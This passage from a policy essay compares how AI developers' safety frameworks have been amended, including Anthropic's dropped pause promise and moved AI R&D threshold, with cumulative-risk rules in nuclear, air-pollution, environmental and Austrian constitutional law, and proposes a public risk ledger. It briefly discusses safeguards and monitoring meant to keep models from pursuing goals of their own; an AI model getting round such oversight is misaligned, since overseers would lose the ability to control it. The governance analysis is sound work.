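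Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, actually pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the added risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the third option, because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. They also point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

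The old rule also caused another problem, which Karnofsky described as "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But a strict rule with a vague trigger can loosen without any amendment if the people applying it keep finding that the trigger hasn't been met.

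Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, draws a different conclusion from the same account. She thinks the pressure shows that companies shouldn't write the rules they are judged by, and that nothing stops them from weakening a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. Her strongest evidence is the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published shortly before California's law SB 53 took effect. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher describes the one Anthropic published to comply as much thinner than its existing policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Because the more detailed policy isn't legally binding, Anthropic could drop the pause without breaking a law it had publicly supported.

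Honesty about constraints is a good defence of how Anthropic made the change but a weaker defence of the change itself, since a company can be candid about accepting a risk that other people will bear. Williams and Freund accept part of this criticism. They write that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting high risk won't cause the alarm that a real pause would. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding transparency, and they think that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

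### A threshold that moved as the models approached it

In March 2025, Anthropic set two thresholds for AI that does AI research, which could make other dangers arrive faster. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.

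On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed the lower AI R&D threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. The new threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one, which according to Williams and Freund is how Anthropic had previously interpreted AI R&D-5. Version 3.0 kept the affirmative case only as a recommendation to the whole industry, though Anthropic promised regular risk reports that could include some of the same material.

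In April, version 3.1 clarified that the doubling meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change the substance, but the new reading is probably more demanding, since researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR checked that section with access to the unredacted report, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and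 Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Then, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It didn't consider its newest released model to have met the threshold by itself. Counting expected progress makes the rule stricter in one respect, because the research behind an acceleration has already happened by the time benchmarks show it.

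The consequences are much lighter than they would have been under version 2.2. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for trouble, fund ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and report on all this to outside reviewers. Under version 2.2, if a model had crossed the higher level, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards in place or had to pause, unless it used the exception for competitors. The comparison isn't exact, because the old threshold applied to a single model and the November finding rests partly on forecasts, but the amendment made a difference in less than nine months.

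### Tightening in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic also tightened its rules in the same months. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. METR's work showed what such a review could find, but Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, which could limit these reviews. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help others go faster.

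In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development and promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI made the same commitment. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises the commitment but reports that evaluators haven't received all the access they were promised, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

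Amodei announced further steps at the end of November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, and the wait could grow. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases. Anthropic took these steps voluntarily, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause.

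The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the waiting period hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if there are six further generations of models, as he assumes for his argument, the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei calls the wait a first small step and an experiment.

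These steps are voluntary actions outside the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes to formalise them over time and proposes similar laws, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was also considering updating the policy to preserve human control over how it develops new models. Until Anthropic writes the 14 days into the policy, it can shorten them to seven without an amendment, a board vote or a changelog entry.

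The public safety goals introduced with version 3.0 have a better record-keeping system. When Anthropic meets or changes a goal, it moves the goal to an archive that preserves the original wording. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that it met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That goal was to build an automated way to find jailbreaks that is at least as good as its outside testers. Anyone can compare the result with the original wording from February.

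### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. Version 2 added reports on whether safeguards were sufficient, but it dropped persuasion from the list of dangers that could hold back a model. It also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and stays more protective than the other developer. The last condition sets a minimum level of protection, but that minimum drops whenever the least careful developer lowers its own protections. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026.

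Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the second, from February 2025, Google described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on what others did. But the third, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation as a danger to track, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list. Companies under similar pressure therefore don't always change their rules in the same direction.

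Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024, Google and OpenAI added similar language within the next six months, and Anthropic made its stronger safeguards conditional in February 2026. This order is equally consistent with each company's exception making the next one's look normal and with the three companies responding separately to the same competitive pressure.

Much of the loosening at OpenAI and Google may happen through the way they interpret their rules. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classed the model as having High cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it admitted it had no robust way to test. The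 same month, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning benchmark, and cited that earlier model's risk evaluations. It later said it had done additional safety tests. In both cases the company interpreted its own rule, and no independent body could settle the question before release.

### Marginal risk

The clauses about competitors all rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. This is the right measure for a single decision, because withholding a model protects nobody if everyone can already download another that gives the same dangerous help.

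When a rule limits only the risk a model adds to what is already available, the baseline rises with each release. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 10 in 100,000 without AI, and an attacker will use whichever available model helps most. Two companies each promise never to release a model that raises the chance by more than 1 in 100,000 above its level with the models already available. The first company's release raises it to 11 in 100,000, the second company's raises it to 12, and after ten releases each it is 30. The table shows what would happen if one or both companies then withdrew every model they had released.

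| Who withdraws its models | Yearly chance per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30 |
| The first company | 30 |
| The second company | 29 |
| Both | 10 |

The first company can correctly show that its models add nothing, and the second that its models add 1, even though together they have added 20. As with the filter and the incinerator, the separate estimates leave out the part of the increase that depends on both companies.

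A fixed baseline would reveal the 20, and some companies use one to decide whether a model is dangerous. METR's survey quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, which counts help beyond the tools available in 2021, and one of Google's thresholds, which counts harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. But their clauses on competitors let both companies choose their safeguards by looking at what others are doing now, so the baseline for safeguards can move.

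If dangerous help is already freely available and can't be withdrawn, though, a comparison with 2021 shows how much the world has changed but not what one company can still prevent. A marginal estimate can be too low even for a single release, because it treats competitors' plans as fixed. In the example, if the second company rushed out each model in response to the first, part of its increases should be attributed to the first company. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks leadership spreads good safeguards too, and Anthropic can point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. A full estimate would have to include both effects, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either.

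Version 3.0 contains a partial remedy. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it must also describe the absolute level of risk, explain how the comparison with competitors affected its decision, and say what it did to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In the example, the second company could have reported an increase of 1 in 100,000 ten times in a row, but under a rule like Anthropic's, its tenth report would also have had to state the total risk of 30 in 100,000.

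## How do regulators and courts already judge small changes together?

When an AI company promises to report the total risk as well as the latest increase, it is doing something public authorities have tried in various forms since the 1970s. Four existing systems, three American and one Austrian, do this in very different ways.

| | What officials count | What they compare it with | Who does the adding | What happens at the limit |
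|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | The yearly chance of damaging the reactor's core | The plant as it now stands for each step, and a fixed figure for the total | The plant's operator, and the regulator checks | The regulator normally refuses a sizeable increase but can still allow a tiny one |
| US air pollution permits | Pollution added to an area | The level when the first large new polluter applied | Each applicant, and the state checks | The state refuses the next permit |
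| US environmental review, until 2025 | The effects of a project together with those of other projects | Usually the present state of the environment | The federal agency that decides on the project | The agency can go ahead if it has considered the total |
| Austria's constitution | Changes to the constitution's basic principles | Those principles, with no agreed date | Parliament, and the Constitutional Court if a case reaches it | The people vote |

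### The chance of damaging a reactor core

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. An operator must apply for an amendment to change something in its licence, such as how often staff test a pump. If the operator supports its request with a risk estimate, NRC staff can judge it under the agency's Regulatory Guide 1.174, the current version of which is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

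The main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's core overheats badly enough to ruin its fuel. Operators estimate it with a model that works through the ways equipment and staff could fail and adds up the chances. The NRC then sorts requests into three bands.

| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, whether or not anyone has calculated the plant's total |
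| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 100 in a million (1 in 10,000) |
| More than 10 in a million | Normally doesn't consider it |

A request also has to pass a second test, with figures ten times lower, for accidents that release radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave. The NRC derived both sets of figures from its safety goals, which limit a plant's risk to the public to a tenth of a percent of the other risks the public faces.

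The NRC considered letting operators drop every measure that wasn't needed for "adequate protection", the minimum that the law requires regardless of cost. It decided instead to allow only small increases in risk, because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep turning up even in a mature industry.

Under the guide, the NRC measures each increase from the plant as it stands, including earlier changes, but compares the total risk with a fixed threshold of 100 in a million. The permitted increase doesn't grow as the total rises, so increases don't compound as they did in the virus laboratories. Suppose a plant starts at 40 in a million and repeatedly asks for increases of 9 in a million. The sixth would take it to 94, but the NRC wouldn't normally consider the seventh because it would take the total to 103.

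This ceiling doesn't constrain the smallest increases. An increase slightly under 1 in a million falls in the lowest band, where nobody has to calculate the plant's total. About sixty of these would take the plant that starts at 40 in a million to the ceiling of 100 in a million. Under the guide, the operator should concentrate on reducing the risk if there are signs that the total is "considerably higher" than the ceiling. But 105 in a million isn't considerably higher, so the guide would still allow the NRC to approve another increase of this size.

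This gap is probably smaller in practice. American plants generally have models that calculate the plant's total risk, so somebody would probably notice the sixtieth request. The NRC also looks harder at any request with figures close to a boundary, and it expects the operator to describe the combined effect of its earlier changes and the trend in the plant's risk. All of this depends on the staff's judgment, as the NRC intends. It calls the boundaries approximate and deliberately draws them as blurred lines.

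### Keeping the running total

The guide's section on cumulative risk (C.6.3.2) explains how an operator should track the combined risk of its changes. Ideally, the operator's risk model already includes every earlier change, so it will capture interactions such as the one between the laboratory's cheaper filter and its cooler incinerator, which two separate reviews missed. The operator should list any requests the NRC has received that the model doesn't yet include, giving for each the calculated increase in risk, the equipment affected, the arguments used to justify it and any safeguards promised in return.

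The list of equipment is useful because it shows when two changes have weakened the same protection, an effect the NRC concedes that models sometimes miss. The NRC also wants the record to show whether an operator uses its model to find reductions in risk, or only to justify increases.

NRC staff are most concerned about changes that affect a large class of equipment. An operator might decide to test every valve of one type half as often. Testing any one valve less often would matter very little, but a fault common to all of them could go unnoticed for longer. If the risk estimates are uncertain, the NRC expects the operator to introduce such a change slowly and track how often the equipment fails.

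Operators can also combine several changes into one package, so that a reduction in risk from one offsets an increase from another. The NRC discourages raising the risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for lowering the risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes. If an operator later wants to alter one part of an approved package, it should explain whether the package would still be acceptable. Otherwise it could get a loosening approved by pairing it with a tightening, then ask to drop the tightening as a separate small change.

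Even a complete running total leaves things out. The NRC acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate how an organisation's performance affects a plant's risk, so the total wouldn't include the kind of drift that preceded the loss of Challenger. The ceiling also applies to each reactor separately. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors had a 100 in a million chance of core damage each year, core damage would occur at one of them about once a century on average.

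An earlier draft of the guide gave more prominence to judging changes together. Its fourth principle, as described in NRC (1997), required that increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" be small. In the current version, the fourth principle covers only the increases, and the instruction to track and consider cumulative effects appears later, among the staff's expectations. The draft was never in force, so this wasn't an amendment. But the five principles no longer mention cumulative effects, so anyone who checks a request only against them could overlook those effects.

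### Changes that never reach the regulator

Under 10 CFR 50.59, operators can make many changes without prior approval. They need approval only if a change meets one of several criteria, such as causing "more than a minimal increase" in how often an accident would happen or in how likely important equipment is to malfunction. Regulatory Guide 1.174 explicitly excludes changes that don't need approval.

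Changes the operator doesn't submit should still raise the total eventually, because the guide says a plant's risk model should reflect the plant as its operator actually runs it, including voluntary changes. But the operator doesn't have to list them as it lists the changes it submitted, and by the time the NRC sees them they are part of the baseline. The test of a minimal increase has the same weakness. The company that wants the change compares it with the plant's safety report "as updated", and the updates include earlier changes, so the company checks only whether the new version is much worse than the last one.

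On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed amending this regulation as part of its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Operators could use calculated risk to show that an increase was no more than minimal, provided the NRC had accepted their risk model in an earlier application and the model fully covered the change. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and the layers of protection that back one another up. The other criteria would stay, and operators could still use engineering judgment instead of numbers.

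The case for the proposal is that a calculated increase is more consistent than an engineer's opinion of what "minimal" means, and that staff could spend their time on more important changes. Unlike opinions, calculated increases can also be added up, which could help with tracking the combined effect of successive changes. The NRC doesn't explain how to do this in its discussion of the proposal, although its separate draft guidance may.

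Suppose the final guidance let operators treat an increase of 0.5 in a million as minimal, and one operator made four such changes a year. The plant that started at 40 in a million would reach 100 in a million after thirty years, well within a reactor's working life, without the NRC approving any of the changes in advance. Requiring operators to report the accumulated total every few years would largely solve this problem.

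A second proposed change would let operators with an approved programme for checking their models make some changes to their methods of analysis that now require NRC approval. An operator generally needs approval to depart from the method in its safety report, unless the new results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. When the NRC adopted this test in 1999, it wanted to allow only a little flexibility where results became less conservative. It now argues that newer methods are often more realistic and that the present rule discourages operators from using them.

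A change of method can hide a change in the plant. Suppose an old, pessimistic method puts the peak temperature of the fuel's cladding at 1,200 kelvin in a bad accident. The operator raises the reactor's power and switches to a newer method, which gives 1,150. The peak seems to have fallen by 50 degrees, but the newer method would have given 1,100 before the power increase, so it has actually risen by 50. In 1997, the NRC's staff therefore insisted that operators use the same valid method to analyze the plant before and after a change. Any running total needs the same rule, or a reviewer can't tell how much of an apparent improvement came from the new method.

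The NRC is already moving in this direction for some new reactors. In June it issued a guide that accepts a risk-based process as an alternative to the usual criteria for certain newly licensed plants (Federal Register, 2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures in the July proposal and reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final rule ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

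Putting 17 measures in one proposal at least lets people see them together, which is better than spreading them over 17 proposals in ten years. But the summary gives an estimate of their combined savings, $1.86 billion, and no combined figure for any change in risk.

### An allowance that permits use up

Congress faced a similar problem with air pollution. American law sets national limits on common pollutants, but in the early 1970s the air in much of the country was far cleaner than those limits required. Factories could have moved into clean areas one at a time, each adding a little pollution, until the air there was as dirty as the law allowed. In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to give each clean area a fixed allowance of added pollution, called an increment.

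For sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal and oil, the allowances for a 24-hour average are as follows.

| Type of area | Permitted increase, in micrograms per cubic metre |
|---|---|
| Class I, such as large national parks | 5 |
| Class II, most other clean areas | 91 |
| Class III, where a state has decided to accept more growth | 182 |

The national health limit at the time was 365, and pollution in an ordinary clean area could rise by about a quarter of that. Suppose the level in a Class II valley starts at 60, which makes its ceiling 151. A power station adds 40 at the worst spot and a smelter adds 35, which leaves 16. If a refinery then applies to add 25, the state has to refuse unless the refinery pollutes less or another source cuts its emissions. The national limit still applies, so a valley that starts at 320 can't go above 365.

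The refinery might complain that it is no worse than the smelter. The virus authority had no good answer to the same complaint when it refused the eleventh laboratory. Under the Clean Air Act, the state can answer that the smelter and the power station had already used up the allowance. This rule is a little unfair because it favors whoever applied first, but everyone knew the total allowance before anyone applied.

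The baseline is the level of pollution when the first large new source in the area applied for a permit after the law took effect. From then on, officials count increases even from sources too small to need this kind of permit. In this respect the Act is stricter than the nuclear guide, under which changes made without approval become part of the baseline. Cuts in pollution restore some of the allowance.

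In many places nobody measured air quality at the baseline date. Applicants therefore use changes in emissions since then, and a computer model of how the pollution spreads, to estimate how much of the allowance is left. The estimate can be no more accurate than the emissions records, which for some areas go back to the 1970s. States must periodically check whether an area has exceeded its allowance and correct their plans if it has.

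A state can raise the ceiling only through a public process, not by approving one permit after another. A governor can reclassify many Class II areas as Class III, which doubles the allowance for sulphur dioxide. This requires public hearings, consultation with state legislators and the agreement of local governments that represent most of the area's residents. The largest national parks have to stay in Class I.

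Small sources can still avoid the count, at least for a time. In 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees the Act, advised states that they could usually treat very small contributions of fine particles as insignificant. The suggested cutoff for a 24-hour average was 1.2 micrograms, while the Class II allowance is 9. Nine plants that each added 1.1 would together exceed the allowance, and none would have had to calculate the combined effect.

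The nine contributions would be counted when a larger plant applied and calculated everyone's total, but by then the allowance would be gone. In 2013, a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of this cutoff after the EPA conceded that its wording didn't let officials demand a full calculation when they needed one. The 2018 advice lets them do so. The cutoff saves a lot of paperwork, and it is fairly safe as long as the officials who use it keep track of how many small sources an area has.

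### A review of the total that lost its own rule

In the United States, cumulative-effect review is most familiar from environmental law. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In 1976, in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, the Supreme Court said that an agency had to consider related proposals together if they were pending at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region.

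The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), an office that advises the president, went much further in its 1978 regulations. It told agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. It warned that serious harm could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" and barred agencies from splitting a project to make its effects look insignificant.

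This definition is unusually broad. Suppose a federal agency has to decide whether to approve a road that would destroy 8 hectares of a marsh. Farms, houses and other roads have already reduced the marsh from 1,000 hectares to 400. The road would take only 2 percent of what is left, but under the 1978 definition the agency would also have to consider the 600 hectares already lost and any housing likely to follow the road.

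The baseline was weaker than this suggests. In 2005, CEQ advised agencies that they could usually describe the present combined effect of past actions without reviewing each one's history. That is sensible if the history adds nothing, but an agency that describes only the marsh as it is today can easily treat 400 hectares as normal.

The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that NEPA requires agencies to be informed, not to choose the least harmful option. An agency could find that the road would destroy what remained of the marsh, record this and approve the road anyway. NEPA wouldn't stop it, though other laws might. The requirement still had some force, because public reports can embarrass officials, and courts could send a decision back if an agency had ignored something important.

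The rule itself then changed several times in a few years.

| Year | What happened | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CEQ deleted the definition of cumulative effects | Reviews had become too long and slow |
| 2022 | CEQ restored it | Agencies should consider the full effects of their decisions |
| 2023 | Congress amended NEPA to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects, without mentioning cumulative ones | Faster permits |
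| February 2025 | CEQ issued a rule rescinding all its NEPA regulations | A presidential order, and doubts about CEQ's power to bind other agencies |
| May 2025 | The Supreme Court narrowed what agencies have to study | Courts had interfered too much |
| July 2026 | The NRC proposed to limit its own reviews to effects that it can regulate | Reviews should concentrate on what the agency can do something about |

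The complaint about length was justified. CEQ found that the most detailed kind of review took four and a half years on average, and the final reports ran to more than 600 pages. An agency that has to consider everyone's actions without a number to compare them to never knows when it has done enough, and opponents can always name another effect it left out. A state applying the Clean Air Act doesn't have this problem, because it can stop once it knows how much of the 91 micrograms is left.

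The Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The responsible agency had produced a report of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found it inadequate because it hadn't properly studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil far away. All eight justices who took part disagreed. The majority held that the agency could concentrate on the railway itself and didn't have to assess other projects separate in time or place. It also told judges to defer to agencies about how far their studies should reach. Three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the agency had no power to reject the railway because of what people did with the oil.

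The case was about the consequences of one large project, not the sum of many small ones, and the Court didn't overrule *Kleppe*. But the 1978 definition required agencies to include the effects of other people's separate projects. An agency that prefers to leave them out can now rely on the Court's reasoning and on CEQ, which pointed out in its February 2025 advice that NEPA doesn't use the term "cumulative effects". Agencies can still study the total under their own procedures, but they are much less likely to lose in court if they don't.

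The NRC's proposal of 7 July 2026 applies similar reasoning to nuclear plants. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*, it would move effects such as dust, air quality, water quality and harm to wildlife outside the core of the NRC's review, unless the NRC has the power to prevent or reduce them. Other authorities regulate many of these effects, but if each authority considers only the effects it controls, none has to consider them all together.

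The magazine also cites a count by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group, which found that at least 21 of the NRC's 67 active rule changes came from a single presidential order of May 2025. They cover reactor licensing, radiation protection, security and more. Each has its own comment period, so anyone concerned about their combined effect has to work it out from at least 21 sets of documents.

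Elections explain most of the changes in the table, so it does not show a slippery slope. The definition of cumulative effects was removed under one president, restored under the next, and removed again when the first returned to office. This was possible because the definition existed only in a regulation, which the office that wrote it could also repeal. Congress wrote the air pollution allowances for sulphur dioxide into the statute, and they have survived every change of government since 1977. They also remained in place after the EPA replaced the 365 limit with a one-hour limit in 2010.

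### When many partial changes become a total one

Austria has a rule of this kind for its constitution. Under Article 44, reproduced in JUSLINE's *Art. 44 B-VG*, parliament's lower house can change constitutional law by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, if at least half its members are present. A "total revision" of the constitution also needs a national referendum.

Austrian lawyers consider an amendment a total revision if it seriously alters any of the few basic principles on which the constitution rests, among them democracy, federalism and the rule of law. Even a one-sentence amendment could qualify. Austria has held one referendum on a total revision, in 1994, when two-thirds of voters approved membership of the European Union.

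A parliament could try to avoid such a vote by moving in steps. To abolish federalism, for example, it could transfer schools from the states to the national government one year, hospitals the next, then planning and policing, until the states had nothing left to decide. Each transfer would be a partial change. Austrian lawyers call the result a *schleichende Gesamtänderung*, a creeping total revision, and many argue that it needs a referendum just as abolishing federalism all at once would.

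Article 44 contains two other obstacles to this plan. The upper house, which represents the states, must approve any reduction in the states' powers by a two-thirds majority. And a third of the members of either house can demand a referendum on a partial change. But this second safeguard weakens as the government's majority grows. The lower house has 183 members. If all of them vote, a constitutional change needs 122 votes, which leaves 61 opponents, exactly the third needed to demand a referendum. If one more member supports the change, its opponents in the lower house are one short and need members of the upper house to demand the referendum.

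For much of the period after 1945, the two largest parties governed together with more than two-thirds of the seats. They passed hundreds of constitutional provisions, many of them on minor subjects and inside ordinary laws. Some were meant to protect a law from the Constitutional Court, which can strike down ordinary laws that conflict with the constitution. In the 1980s, for instance, the Court rejected a limit on the number of taxi licences, and parliament passed the limit again as constitutional law.

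The Court accepted the idea of a creeping total revision in 1988, when it said that measures with only partial effect could amount to a total revision if parliament adopted enough of them. But it doesn't seem to have ever struck anything down for this reason.

In the closest case, from 2001, the Court annulled a constitutional provision because parliament should have held a referendum on it. The provision gave constitutional status to the state laws then in force on the bodies that heard disputes about public contracts, whatever those laws contained. The subject was small, but the Court held that parliament had exempted a whole group of laws from the constitution, and that this undermined the rule of law. The provision went too far by itself, so the Court didn't have to judge the combined effect of several changes.

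The creeping version would be harder for a court to apply because there is no unit for counting changes to a principle and no agreed baseline. The Court could use the constitution as it stood after the 1994 vote. Each later referendum would then set a new baseline, but an ordinary two-thirds majority could not, so parliament couldn't gradually redefine what counts as normal. The Court could instead use the constitution of 1920, but the people never voted on it, and most of today's voters have never lived under it.

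The Court would also have to decide what to annul. If the transfer of policing is the tenth step and the Court thinks the first nine were acceptable, it could strike down only the tenth, although that step may be no bigger than the others. The parliament would reasonably ask why it could move hospitals without a referendum but not the police. The Court could instead strike down all ten, but that would undo arrangements people have relied on for years. Striking down only the tenth is much easier, and the Clean Air Act treats the refinery the same way. But the refinery could look up its remaining allowance before it applied, whereas an Austrian parliament would learn where the limit was only after crossing it.

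## Would cumulative-effect review work for rules against catastrophe?

The nuclear ceiling and the pollution allowance limit harms that officials can estimate or measure fairly well. No published study appears to examine cumulative-effect review for a rule against a danger that could end a civilisation. The case for using it on such rules relies on arithmetic and on inference from those other systems, so the best available test is to design a review and look for ways around it.

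### A ledger

Suppose a rule on dangerous viruses initially leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year. The authority keeps a public ledger of every amendment and its estimated effect on that risk. A single amendment may add at most 0.1 in 10,000, and all amendments together may add at most 0.5 in 10,000, a total called the risk budget. An amendment that would exceed either limit can pass only through a harder procedure, such as a two-thirds vote of the legislature.

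Twelve applicants then ask for amendments that each add 0.09. If the authority had only the limit on single amendments, all twelve would pass, and the yearly risk would rise to 2.08 in 10,000. The chance of a catastrophe over a century would rise from about 1 percent to about 2 percent. With the budget, the first five amendments pass and use up 0.45. The sixth would bring the total to 0.54, so it goes to the legislature.

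Like the refinery, the sixth applicant can complain that her amendment is no worse than the first. The legislature should judge the whole rise from 1 to 1.54 in 10,000. If it approves that rise, it can also grant a new budget, but the ledger should keep measuring increases from the original 1. Otherwise ten votes that each granted another 0.5 could take the risk to 6 in 10,000, while each vote appeared to add no more than the first.

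### Starting again from zero

Now suppose the authority tidies up the rule after every fourth amendment, publishes a clean text and opens a new ledger.

| Amendments passed | Yearly risk, per 10,000 | Ledger that counts from the original rule | Ledger that restarts after every fourth amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.36, then 0 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1.54 | 0.54, over the budget | 0.18 |
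| 8 | 1.72 | 0.72 | 0.36, then 0 |
| 12 | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.36, then 0 |

The restarted ledger never goes above 0.36, so the authority would never exceed its budget, even though the risk after a hundred amendments would be ten times the original. This could happen without anyone intending it. An authority might open a new ledger because it has merged with another agency, bought a better risk model or rewritten the rule in plainer language.

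Something similar seems to happen with AI developers' safety rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these rules and checked each change against the developer's published account of the revision. The eight revisions with such an account contained 392 changes that mattered. The accounts failed to identify 64 percent of them, or 30 percent if naming the general type of change is enough. They missed 70 percent of the weakened commitments and 52 percent of the strengthened ones. Someone who audits a company against the current text alone accepts all the earlier changes as the baseline. The percentages are rough, because AI models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently.

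California requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their safety rules, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why they changed. Neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu proposes a list that also gives the direction of each change, which would provide most of what a ledger needs except the numbers. The authority should also archive the original rule and allow the count to restart only through the harder procedure.

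### When the numbers are bad

For some dangers, nobody can estimate how much risk an amendment adds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that their models had triggered early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a danger threshold. A company in that position can't tell whether an amendment adds a risk of 0.09 or 0.9.

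A budget still does some good when the estimates are wrong. Suppose the virus authority's staff always underestimate by a factor of ten, so each amendment really adds 0.9 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. Without a budget, the twelve amendments would raise that risk to 11.8 in 10,000. With one, amendments under the ordinary procedure would stop at 5.5, which is far higher than the staff believe but less than half the risk without a budget.

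If an amendment has no credible estimate, the authority could enter 0.1, the most that a single amendment may add. Five of these would exhaust the budget. The ledger would then be little more than a count of amendments, with trivial and serious changes counted the same, but applicants with trivial changes would have a reason to pay for evidence. An amendment that could plausibly add far more than 0.1 should go straight to the legislature.

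Estimating each amendment's risk separately also misses interactions like the one between the laboratory's filter and incinerator, so the authority would have to recalculate the ledger's total for the whole arrangement with each proposal. If nobody can do that calculation, the authority can at least record which safeguards each amendment weakens, and send any amendment that weakens the last good backup to the legislature, whatever its estimated risk.

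Whoever produces the estimates will have a lot of power. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, and that because outsiders often can't compare or audit them, a company can justify the pace it prefers while claiming to be about as careful as its competitors. The temptation to underestimate risk grows as a budget runs out. Once the virus authority has used 0.45, an applicant whose amendment adds 0.09 has a strong incentive to get it estimated at 0.05.

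Approval by a company's own board is a weak check on gradual loosening. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clause that lets a developer relax its thresholds if public evidence emerges that more capable models can spread safely. The directors must approve the change, with input from outside advisers, but they have an interest in what the company can sell.

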